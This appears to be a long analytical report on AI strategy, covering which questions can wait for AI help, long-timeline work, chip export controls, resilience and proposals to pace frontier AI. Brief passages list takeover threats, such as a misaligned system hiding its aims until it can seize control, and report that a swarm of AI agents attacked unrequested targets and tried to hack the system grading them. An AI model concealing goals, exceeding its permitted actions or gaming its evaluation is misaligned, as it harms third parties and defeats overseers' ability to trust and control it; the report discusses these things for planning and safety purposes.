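It is unclear from the public record who is right. Either way, employees at OpenAI now have reason to hesitate before telling an assessor something that worries them, and a month's delay in a warning could use up much of a short lead. Hobbhahn doubted that companies could build a strong safety culture in two or three years. But a company could adopt a written rule within weeks on what staff may tell embedded assessors, with protection for those who follow it.

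## Which strategic questions must be answered before AI can help?

If AI can soon do much of the technical safety research, it may soon do much of the thinking about strategy too. Macrostrategy researchers would then do best to work on questions that need answers before that help arrives, or that affect how good the help will be. Other questions, however important, could wait until they take much less work to answer. This is a good way to choose between questions of similar value, but it depends on a guess about the order in which AI will gain its abilities. If AI learns to build better AI long before it learns to give good strategic advice, people will have to answer many questions that now seem safe to postpone.

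### Why human thinking time is scarce

Probably only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research on AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*. They have far more open questions than they can study. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and a co-author start from this shortage in *Which questions can't we punt?*, a 2026 essay for Forethought. (To punt a question is to put it off.)

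They expect AI and growing human attention to enormously increase the world's capacity for strategic research. In his 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt assumed that each doubling of the total work on a question helps equally. If so, and if later work multiplies that total by 100, an hour of work today achieves only about 1% of what it would have achieved without the later work. The exceptions are work that pays off before the increase and work that makes the increase happen sooner or improves it.

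Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore want strategists to focus on the "early period", which ends a month or two after strategic research capacity reaches 100 times today's level. The extra month or two gives the new capacity time to produce results. Their "eyeballed guess" is that this will take about five years, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15. They define the period by research capacity, so nobody knows how much else will happen in it. It could be fairly quiet if AI becomes good at strategy early, or include most of the upheaval if that happens late.

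### A test for leaving a question out

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues assume that questions about later stages, such as how to govern superintelligence, can wait unless there is a definite reason to answer them now. One reason is that a decision during the early period may depend on the answer. Another is that the answer may show which early choices will be hard to reverse, and so what position the world should be in when that period ends. A third is that working on the question now may allow AI to help sooner.

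Their list of questions to keep has five groups.

| Group | One of its questions |
|---|---|
| Understanding the early period | Which human institutions will still matter, and which will fall behind? |
| Preparing for early challenges | Which checks and balances will stop working once AI plays a large part in government and business? |
| Looking ahead | Which conditions at the end of the early period make a good outcome more likely? |
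| Finding levers | Which kinds of work should people automate first? |
| Clarifying basic concepts | Which AI systems should we think of as separate entities, and which as tools? |

The last group, questions about concepts, may be urgent even though such questions rarely are. AI may learn to do strategic research with existing concepts before it can invent better ones, and better concepts from people would then improve a great deal of its later work. Some of these questions, such as how beings of vastly different size and intelligence could live together on good terms, may also need many years of successive steps.

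The test excludes a lot of work that people in the field consider important. This includes detailed legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents, most work on preventing coups that only very strong AI would make possible, and working out exactly which goals would make a misaligned AI prefer a bargain to sabotage. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would still usually give an excluded question a quick first answer, in case they are wrong that it can wait. They would also keep asking when each issue is likely to arise.

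They contrast this approach with three other attitudes. Some people think the strategy is basically settled and only implementation remains, which is hard to accept while nobody can say which checks and balances will fail. Others start with the biggest questions and follow the arguments to whatever will matter most in the end. This tends to lead them to idealised problems, because it can be easier to reason about AI of unlimited intelligence than about the AI of 2028. A third group thinks we know so little that researchers should follow their curiosity. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think each attitude has its place, but more people should adopt theirs.

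### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the fullest account of why some problems cannot wait for AI to solve them. It responds to the view that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for, because a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make every other problem irrelevant, while an aligned one will solve the others for us.

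Their reply begins with speed. They think AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. In their model,

growth rate of technology = *α* × (*C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3)^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4)

where *C* is cognitive labour, *P* is physical labour and equipment, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is a constant. With *P* fixed, making technology grow ten times as fast takes about 80 times as much cognitive labour, because 10^(1/(0.7 × 0.75)) ≈ 80. The last term shrinks as technology advances and ideas become harder to find, so labour must also keep growing. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If 5% is enough to sustain today's pace, sustaining ten times that pace through cognitive labour alone requires such labour to roughly double every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that AI's cognitive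 labour was growing more than twentyfold a year, which leaves a wide margin.

The formula may overestimate the speed-up, because it assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. For example, no amount of thinking can show within a week whether a drug is safe after five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science far ahead of particle physics and drug development. But their case for preparation would hold even if the speed-up were much smaller, since it requires only that technology change faster than the institutions that have to respond.

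"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" presents a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within a day, it would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. Human thought and official timetables would not speed up along with the technology, so it would be as if people had lived through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

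MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a *grand challenge* if how we handle it would change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. The table lists eight, with the main reasons they give for not leaving each to superintelligence.

| Challenge | Example | Why it may not wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | A misaligned system hides its aims until it can seize control | May come before AI can help |
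| Highly destructive technology | Engineered pathogens, or swarms of insect-sized armed drones | May come before AI can help |
| Concentration of power | An automated army that obeys one person | May come before AI can help, and chances to prevent it close early |
| Damage to public reasoning | Tireless, personally tailored propaganda | May come before AI can help |
| Lock-in of values | A regime staffed by AI whose loyalty never changes | Chances to prevent it close early |
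| AI agents and digital minds | Whether an AI may own property or refuse a task | Chances to set good rules close early |
| Space governance | Who may claim resources beyond Earth | Chances to set good rules close early |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that cut corners on safety grow fastest | Chances to restrain it close early |

Their list also includes the opportunity to share enormous new wealth, which people might waste, and challenges that nobody has yet imagined.

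MacAskill and Moorhouse think a human seizure of power would probably come before an AI takeover. AI can take over a country more easily if powerful people are already helping it. Once those people control the superintelligence, nobody else can ask it to restore the balance of power.

Opportunities can also close early because institutions are slow. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so whoever is in charge when the explosion begins may still be there when it ends. Machine-learning researchers have influence now because AI companies need them, and they could use it by agreeing to refuse work for companies that cross certain lines. They will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

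Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The US and China could each promise that, if it got there first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose a country has a one-in-five chance of winning everything, and values resources by their square root, so that four times as much is worth twice as much. A guaranteed fifth of the resources is then worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45 of the whole prize, while the gamble is worth 0.20. Once a country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. The argument holds for a country with these values, but one that valued every unit of resources equally would be indifferent between the two options. The greater difficulty is that a winner strong enough to dominate the world could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard.

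They think some work is less urgent. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster. Nanotechnology and ways of reshaping human preferences will probably arrive late, so they think only a few people should develop expertise in these areas now.

### Two questions put to the test

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the division of space as an example of a question that can wait. Nobody needs to know how to divide distant galaxies, or how to enforce the division, until someone can send probes there. By then people should have far more help from AI. An answer worked out today would probably be worse, and would have little influence.

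Whether to restrict missions beyond the Solar System is a narrower question than how to divide space, and it may be more urgent. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest banning such missions unless they have broad international consent, which would leave the division of space to later, better-informed people. They expected countries to make major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last important treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. In November 2026 Forethought's podcast discussed why SpaceX could give the US about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the US could then lock rivals out of space. If it could, the time to negotiate on roughly equal terms could end before AI is much help. But a treaty might not restrain a country with such a lead, so the question justifies only a modest effort by a few specialists.

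The second case illustrates the test but does not come from the essay. Suppose an AI company is about to automate its research, and someone has to decide who may give the system instructions. Could the chief executive alone order it to change its successor's goals, or to hide a project from the security team? Would a second person have to approve such an order, and who would see the record of it?

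These questions clearly must be answered before AI can help. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Whenever it arrives, the company must settle the rules for controlling it before switching it on. The system's strategic advice would come too late to shape the first version of those rules, and somebody would already control the system giving it. The choice may also be hard to reverse, since a person with sole command of the system could use it to stay in command.

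Deciding how an AI should behave takes serious thought as well as drafting. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an AI instructed both to uphold the US Constitution and to obey the President, and ask what it should do if the President gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Someone has to decide how sure the AI must be before it refuses, because refusing too readily would make it a power in its own right, while hardly ever refusing would offer little protection against a coup.

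### How much a chance of later help should count

Toby Ord raised the most precise objection in a comment on the essay. The argument for waiting would work, Ord wrote, if we knew for certain which questions would receive 100 times as much work before anyone needed the answers. We don't know that. Suppose there is a chance *q* that this happens, which makes work done now worth 1% as much, and otherwise no extra work appears. The value of working on the question now, compared with an equally good question that AI will not reach in time, is

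(1 − *q*) + 0.01*q*

| Chance of ample AI help in time | Value that work now keeps | How much better the question must be to compete |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 2 times |
| 90% | 11% | 9 times |
| 99% | 2% | 50 times |

A 50% chance that AI will answer a question in time halves the expected value of working on it now. But a person's best question in one area is fairly often more than twice as good as their best in another, so many people should still carry on with late-stage questions. Ord thinks it is hard to justify a chance above 90% for most topics, because outsiders may not have access to the best AI, people may need the answer early so they have time to win others over, and AI's engineering skill may take off well before its skill in philosophy.

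Ord applied the same reasoning to the field as a whole. If each doubling of work helps equally, the best amount of work on a question is proportional to the chance that AI won't answer it in time. If three questions are equally important and the chances of ample help from AI are 0%, 50% and 90%, sixteen researchers should split into groups of about ten, five and one. This split involves considerably more late-stage work than giving each question a quick first answer.

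Cotton-Barratt accepted the arithmetic but thought Ord was too doubtful about future help. He suggested that people before the Industrial Revolution could have predicted that humanity would be able to think far more about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon. He also argued that anyone who works on a late-stage question should plan specifically for worlds where AI's help doesn't arrive. Those worlds are probably worse, but he was unsure whether people could do more or less good in them. Making the help more likely to arrive might be better still.

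The Moon comparison is convincing for settling other galaxies, which depends on a long series of inventions, but much weaker for a problem that could arise within months of automated AI research. AI's current strengths also support Ord's view. Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some models can now make good use of far more computing power on a single task than they used on one in training. This probably works best where small steps forward are easy to recognise, as in mathematics or hacking. Strategy has few such signs of progress, so AI may become superb at research on algorithms while its strategic advice improves more slowly.

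### Advice that is wrong, late or ignored

AI's advice could also arrive in time but still be bad. Redwood Research argues that AI in charge of strategy would need wisdom, meaning sound judgement even where it gets little or no feedback and people cannot effectively check its work. One option it considers is for people to keep making the strategic choices, while handing other work to AI, until later systems can be trusted with strategy too. Strategy might then be one of the last jobs people hand over, so anyone who postpones strategic questions because they expect AI to take them on early could wait longer than they planned.

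Early experiments give some reason for caution. *AI as Strategist* (Johns Hopkins University Press, 2026) describes tests in which even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into spirals of move and countermove. It warns that if AI makes strategy at machine speed, human leaders may become helpless observers. According to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, AI already rivals seasoned professionals at generating plausible options for business strategy. But a plausible option can still be a mistake, and a busy official may not be able to tell.

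A reasonable reply is that people can use AI's help without handing over the decision. A strategist who asks an AI for twenty arguments and checks each one takes much less risk than one who follows its instructions. AI systems could also earn trust through forecasts that people later check against events, although a system that forecasts well may still give poor ethical advice. Forethought's *Strategic awareness tools* sketches AI tools meant to give people a more accurate picture of their situation, in the hope that others will build them. If bad advice is the main danger, then how to improve that advice is one of the questions people cannot leave for later.

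Late advice is harder to deal with. Suppose AI research becomes fully automated at the end of 2027, but strategic research capacity does not reach 100 times today's level until 2030. The early period, as the essay defines it, would then include two or more years of extremely rapid change. Coups that need very strong AI could become possible during that period, though Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mostly set them aside. Their definition allows for this, but researchers have to choose their questions now, before they know which ability will come first. Anyone who thinks automated AI research is likely to come first should keep more of the "late" questions on the list.

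Leaders may also ignore good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials can already consult impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for loyalty, personal acquaintance or shared ideology. Access to AI is another problem. In 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the strongest models available to the public. Governments can fix this by changing procurement rules and training staff, and doing so even a few months sooner could matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion. But leaders ignored good advice long before AI, and a strategist who expects them to keep doing so has a reason to start building support for important ideas now, even if AI could later state them better.

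### Mistakes about what can wait

To judge that a question can wait, people must know roughly when they will need the answer and what else depends on it. That takes some understanding of the later stages, which people following this approach would study less. A quick first look at each question reduces the risk of postponing the wrong ones, but it may miss a connection that only months of work would reveal. 80,000 Hours adds that nobody really knows which risks will prove most urgent, and recommends that at least some people keep looking further ahead.

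The history of AI welfare supports this. Researchers such as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom took up the moral status of AI systems when the question seemed remote, and 80,000 Hours notes that it is now on Anthropic's agenda. A strict rule against late-stage questions might have excluded their work. But a few people were enough to start that work, so the example supports small early efforts more than large ones.

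If AI's help takes 15 years instead of five, the excluded questions could go without serious study until about 2041. By then there might be no experts left on those questions to guide the AI or judge its answers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues can reply that a longer wait also leaves more time to correct the mistake, and that they never wanted everyone to follow their approach. This reply holds only if someone notices the wait has become long. A research group could choose a date now, perhaps the end of 2028, and reconsider its excluded questions if AI has not greatly increased the group's output by then.

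One reader of the essay wondered whether Forethought should do strategy at all if it plans to leave so much of it to AI. The group could instead put nearly all its effort into making that handover go well. But the two jobs are probably hard to separate, because people who have never worked through a difficult strategic question will struggle to tell whether an AI has answered one well. The same reader observed that it is easier to hire for work one knows how to do.

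## What becomes worth doing if there are five to fifteen years?

Nearly all work that needs a new institution or long training would take more than one or two years, but much of it could be finished in time if transformative AI arrives between late 2031 and late 2041. People could train new researchers from their first degree onwards, found organisations, and negotiate a treaty. The leading companies and governments may have changed by then, though, so a plan built around today's leaders could fail even if there is enough time to carry it out.

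### Work that pays off slowly

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord lists work that can achieve a great deal, but only after several years. Examples include founding a research field, an organisation or a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, finishing a doctorate, training students in AI safety or governance, and rising through a government or another large organisation. Someone who considered only the effects over the next three years would usually find better options. Ord thinks people working on transformative AI probably underrate this kind of work.

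The main reason is compounding. In 2009 Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined since, and Ord says that together they have thousands of times the impact he would have had by giving alone.

A thousandfold gain over 17 years is about ten doublings, or one every 20 months. An organisation that kept up that pace would be about 8 times its original size after five years, 60 times after ten and 450 times after fifteen. Most of the gain comes late, so this kind of work is far more valuable with fifteen years to go than with five.

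The risk that AI arrives before a long project matures lowers the project's expected value by much less than compounding growth can raise it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord suggests that this risk could cut the expected value of a project lasting five years by a fifth, or even by half. That matters little if the project would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much as the alternative. He forecasts a slightly more than 50% chance that transformative AI will take more than ten years, so a project that would grow sixtyfold in ten years would still be worth about thirty times its original size in expectation.

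That multiple assumes the project succeeds, and Ord's other examples are also successes. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, but he now meets many people who say it drew them into the field. When he first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. Hundreds of people now work in it, and many governments want their help.

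The history of AI governance shows that a decade can be enough to build a field from almost nothing. It is much weaker evidence of how a new field would do, because Ord chose his examples after they had succeeded, and fields that attracted almost no researchers are mostly forgotten. Governments might also have found advisers after ChatGPT even if nobody had worked on AI governance beforehand.

Suppose one venture in ten grows sixtyfold and the rest achieve nothing. The average gain is then six, and the chance of AI arriving first cuts it to about three. If only one in a hundred succeeds, the same calculation gives 0.3, and the founder would have done better to work on the problem directly. The success rate can therefore matter more than when AI arrives, and nobody seems to have measured it.

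### Strategies that gain most from more time

Safety research in China is one of the clearest examples of work that longer timelines make more worthwhile. Taylor and MacAskill argue in a note for Forethought that a strong research community there would probably take a long time to build, and that China's attitude to safety is more likely to matter if advanced AI arrives later. By Taylor's guesses, China is three times as likely to gain a decisive advantage in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one. China may also be better than the US at expanding industrial production quickly, which would help it if chip production drove a later intelligence explosion.

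Supporting junior politicians becomes more worthwhile because early posts can lead to more influential ones. A candidate who wins state office in 2028 would be too late to influence a transition in 2027, but could be in Congress by the mid-2030s. Most such candidates will never get that far, and some will change their views, so a donor would have to back many of them. Outreach to students also becomes more worthwhile, since someone who began a first degree this autumn and went on to a doctorate would finish around 2035.

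Policy in *middle powers*, countries such as the UK, France and Japan with large economies that trail the US and China in AI, also becomes more promising. Ord told Wiblin that trying to build a European alternative to American AI would be pointless with two years left, but could be the most important thing to do with ten, as could building an international alternative to a single dominant national programme. Data centres and skilled teams take years to build, and Ord doubts that anyone can know whether the US will still be a dependable ally of Europe by the late 2030s. But another competitor could make the race harder to slow. Middle powers could avoid that problem by writing good safety rules or offering to host inspections instead.

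A treaty needs time partly because its members need a way to check each other's compliance. During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear-capable bombers. Someone eventually proposed sawing the aircraft in half and pulling the halves apart on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people reach such ideas only after long thought, and that many who call an AI treaty unverifiable have given the question less than a day. He suggests physical inspections, chips that work only if they can report their location, and having each side destroy the same amount of computing power.

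The bomber example is an encouraging case of human ingenuity, but chips are much easier to hide than aircraft. Delay could also make checking harder. Nobody knows exactly how many advanced chips smugglers have already taken into China, and a location check built into American chips would not cover chips that China designed and made itself. Research on verification therefore has to start early and cover chips from any country. It would be useful for many kinds of agreement, including the proposed moratoriums on superintelligence.

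More time also makes foundational research more worthwhile. Hobbhahn's plan for 2027 could not rely on breakthroughs in interpretability or scalable oversight. With ten years, researchers can attempt them and recover from some failures. They can also look for alternatives to current alignment methods, a project Ord considers worth several years. A long wait would suggest that current methods of building AI had stalled, so the AI of 2035 might work differently from today's. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before Ord's essay. Research that does not depend on one design, such as work on how to tell whether any learning system is hiding its goals, is the most likely to remain useful.

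### A comparison from 2022

In 2022 the AI governance researcher Siméon Campos compared strategies that would matter more if AGI came before 2030 with those that would matter more if it came later. He gave each judgement a percentage to show how confident he was that the point applied more to one period than the other, not how likely a strategy was to work.

| Campos's judgement in 2022 | Confidence | How it looks in December 2026 |
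|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, an organisation already trying to build AGI will be the one to succeed | 85% | Still likely, though his list of contenders did not name Anthropic |
| Before 2030, work on how AI companies govern themselves matters more | 75% | Holds |
| Before 2030, national policy will have no strong positive effect | 70% | Too early to say for safety rules, but governments can act fast on chips |
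| Before 2030, people should avoid publicising AGI risk | 60% | Out of date by its own terms |
| After 2030, China is more likely to lead | 85% | Holds, though new US controls have slowed Chinese companies |
| After 2030, general community building matters more | 90% | Holds, but 2030 is now much closer |

Campos advised against publicity because he feared that warnings about powerful AI would persuade governments to join the race. He said his advice applied only while governments knew little about AGI. The US government now rewrites its export rules to keep AI chips from China, so that condition no longer holds.

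Campos had doubts about national policy because he thought strict American rules on how companies train AI would need a major shift in public opinion, which would probably take more than seven years. One commenter replied that governments would be central anyway, as they are in cyberwarfare, where private companies do much of the work but states fund and direct it. The chip rules support the commenter by showing that governments can act quickly, but they don't refute Campos, because they restrict who can train powerful AI rather than how anyone trains it.

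Some of these judgements depend on the calendar, such as which companies lead before 2030. Others depend on the length of the wait, such as whether a campaign has time to change public opinion. If Campos was right about how long that takes, a campaign that starts now won't change public opinion until 2034 or later. His reasons for doubting national policy before 2030 would then apply to most cases where advanced AI arrives in the early 2030s. In 2022 he called five to ten years a short wait, but that range now falls within the medium one.

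Campos also thought that people with more time should be more selective. He considered an important organisation that does not exist yet, where the two people who want to found it are good but not ideal. If AGI will arrive after 2030, he thought it was probably best to wait a couple of years for better founders. This advice is weaker if the organisation would grow quickly. If it would double in size every 20 months, a two-year delay makes it less than half as large on any later date, so the better founders would need to be more than twice as effective to make up for the delay. Waiting makes more sense when the organisation will not grow much, or when a bad start could discredit the whole field.

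### Plans that outlast today's leaders

By 2035 an investment crash or a newer rival may have displaced today's leading AI companies. Ord told Wiblin that the longer advanced AI takes to arrive, the more likely national or international projects are to replace companies at the frontier. If either happens, a promise that a safety group won from Anthropic or OpenAI would be worth little, but a new company or government laboratory could still adopt a tested standard for monitoring AI.

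In his essay for Forethought, Ord concludes that people who take longer timelines seriously should spend less time following the daily news about which company is ahead. They should also be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever now runs the companies and governments, and should avoid statements that will make them look foolish if nothing dramatic happens by 2035. Someone who tells a minister that AI will transform the world by 2028 may get attention this year, but if the prediction is wrong, the minister may ignore them for the following decade.

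Ideas that look hopeless today deserve more attention for the same reason. If AI put a large share of people out of work, promising to slow it down could win elections. But angry voters would mainly want protection from AI that takes jobs, and a law against automated call centres would not stop a secretive project to automate AI research. Someone needs to draft measures that address both before politicians start looking for them. People could also use the time to design institutions for a society with little work left for humans, which Ord lists among the projects that need many years.

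### Export controls across timelines

American export controls on AI chips may help if AI arrives soon and do harm if it arrives late. They deny Chinese companies computing power now, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. By 2035 China would have had 13 years to learn to do without American chips. According to Ord's essay for Forethought, White House officials considered this danger when they drafted the controls, but were focused on shorter timelines.

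The short-term effects are already visible. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes three kinds of American help that Chinese companies have relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China, and the outputs of American models, which they use to train their own (*distillation*). In November 2026 the US government and the American AI companies acted against all three. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that a new rule restricting remote access, among other things, took effect three days after the government issued it.

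Tencent has said that its next model will be late, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly before returning to its previous pace in 2028 (EconoTimes, *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, 2026). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take 12 months or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a CNBC report that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could widen through 2027.

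Evidence that the controls will backfire is more mixed. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that Chinese companies have benefited from the restrictions. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) links the controls to China's drive for self-sufficiency and cites the memory-chip maker CXMT, whose third-quarter revenue was about seven times that of a year earlier. But Zhang writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and CXMT's chief executive attributed the rise to greater capacity, faster production and high prices during a worldwide shortage. China also wanted its own chip industry before the controls began, so some of this growth would have happened anyway.

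Suppose the controls lengthen the American lead by six months if transformative AI arrives within five years, and shorten it by six months if it arrives later. Ord's forecast gives a 20% chance of arrival within five years, so on that forecast the controls would shorten the lead by an expected 3.6 months (0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 6 = −3.6). Someone who put the chance at 80% would expect them to lengthen it by 3.6 months. Two officials could therefore agree on what the controls do in each case and still disagree about whether to keep them. Months of lead may also be worth more in a fast, early takeoff, but only if the leading company chose to use them for safety research.

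The kind of control also matters. A ban on selling chipmaking machines should hold up better over ten years than a ban on selling finished chips, because both give China more reason to make its own chips but only the first takes away some of the means. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that the US is weighing further curbs on this equipment. Even well-chosen controls could get in the way of other work for medium timelines. In 2022 Campos warned against presenting AI governance as a contest between the US and China, because Chinese developers might see safety as something that domineering Americans were trying to impose on them.

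### Institutions and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a different reason to invest in slow work. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They criticise both people who assume superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat today's institutions as fixed and try to fit AI around them.

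In medicine, for example, Kapoor and his co-authors agree with sceptics that years-long clinical trials are an obstacle to superintelligence soon curing nearly every disease. But they ask whether that obstacle can change, for instance by replacing some trials with computer simulations or redesigning the way regulators work. Such reforms take years and do not depend on which company has the best model.

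They also want *resilience*, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, to become central to managing AI risk, and they call it the most neglected defence today. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so alignment and attempts to restrict access will not be enough. A perfectly obedient model would also follow harmful orders. A hospital that can keep treating patients after an attack on its computers is safer no matter who built the AI used in the attack.

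Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that resilience does not appear by itself because destructive uses of a new technology are easier to find than constructive ones. Each invention therefore begins with a period in which society has not yet learned to handle the harm. Laws and customs eventually catch up, but if inventions come faster than institutions can absorb them, these unprotected periods start to overlap.

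AI may not spread slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that its use in safety-critical areas lags decades behind invention. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky's *Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the US, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. If so, there is less reason to expect a slow spread and more need for resilience.

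The main objection is that slowly built resilience helps little if takeoff is fast and early. Suppose a country needs ten years to prepare its hospitals, power grids and water systems for serious attacks, and makes equal progress each year. If AI research becomes fully automated at the end of 2027, about a tenth of the work will be complete. Society may also lose the chance to learn from small disasters. Ord warns that five years of AI progress in a single year could skip the failures that would otherwise have led to regulation or safer designs. Even complete preparations might not stop a superintelligence that could find weaknesses the planners had never imagined.

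Kapoor and colleagues would say such a takeoff is much less likely than its forecasters think. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This is evidence against an imminent takeoff, though the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. Their argument about slow organisations, like Ord's point about diffusion, has little bearing on research inside AI companies, so slow institutions could delay AI's benefits for years without delaying AI that could seize control.

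If advanced AI seems five to fifteen years away, resilience to misuse and accidents deserves a high priority, but it cannot replace alignment work, because AI could arrive sooner. Some resilience measures take only a few months. For example, a water company can fix known flaws in its software and practise running its pumps by hand.

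## Can superintelligence be delayed, and what would delay buy?

When superintelligence arrives depends partly on whether companies and governments choose to slow AI down. One company acting alone could probably delay dangerous AI by days or weeks, and the US acting alone by months. A delay of years would need an agreement between the US and China, which even the people proposing one think is unlikely. Whether a delay reduces risk depends partly on how people use the time, and a badly designed delay could end in a faster and more dangerous race.

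### What one company can do

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they make their models more capable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR later found evidence of this at Anthropic. His second reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

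He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not propose stopping. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a comparison that likens pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine to the car.

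In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and powers to pace the most advanced models. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day version.

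Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

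In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The figure is so small because the model assumes that Anthropic's research continues during the six-week delay. Staff can use that time to improve the methods for the training run, so the run should produce a better AI model when it happens. Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of the new AI model's help with research. If, for illustration, that help would make research 5% to 7% faster than it is with the current AI model, Anthropic would lose between 42 × 0.05 = 2.1 and 42 × 0.07 = 2.9 days of progress by going without it for 42 days.

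A waiting period has a larger effect because it slows every turn of the feedback loop. Companies have to wait before using each new model to help build the next, and the delays add up. Lifland expects a 14-day wait, if kept throughout the takeoff, to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

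Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He and Lifland could both be right, since he is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back and Lifland is describing when dangerous AI arrives. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic has given up very little of its research lead, even if its next product comes out six weeks late. It is better to judge the delay by whether the model's security and alignment improve. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay.

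The deeper disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, and that the right choices could make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so on this view slowing down only in America cannot be enough.

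### What the US could do alone

Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a simple domestic rule in a July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The government could require AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and training, which now use perhaps half. He guessed that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%, so two years' worth of progress would take 2.7 to 4 years. Customers would pay slightly lower prices.

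Lifland also prefers limits on research computing to Amodei's idea of blocking models that become more capable without becoming safer. Officials can check roughly what a data centre is doing much more easily than they can judge whether a new model is safe. Lifland still thinks the government should have the power to block dangerous models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks themselves.

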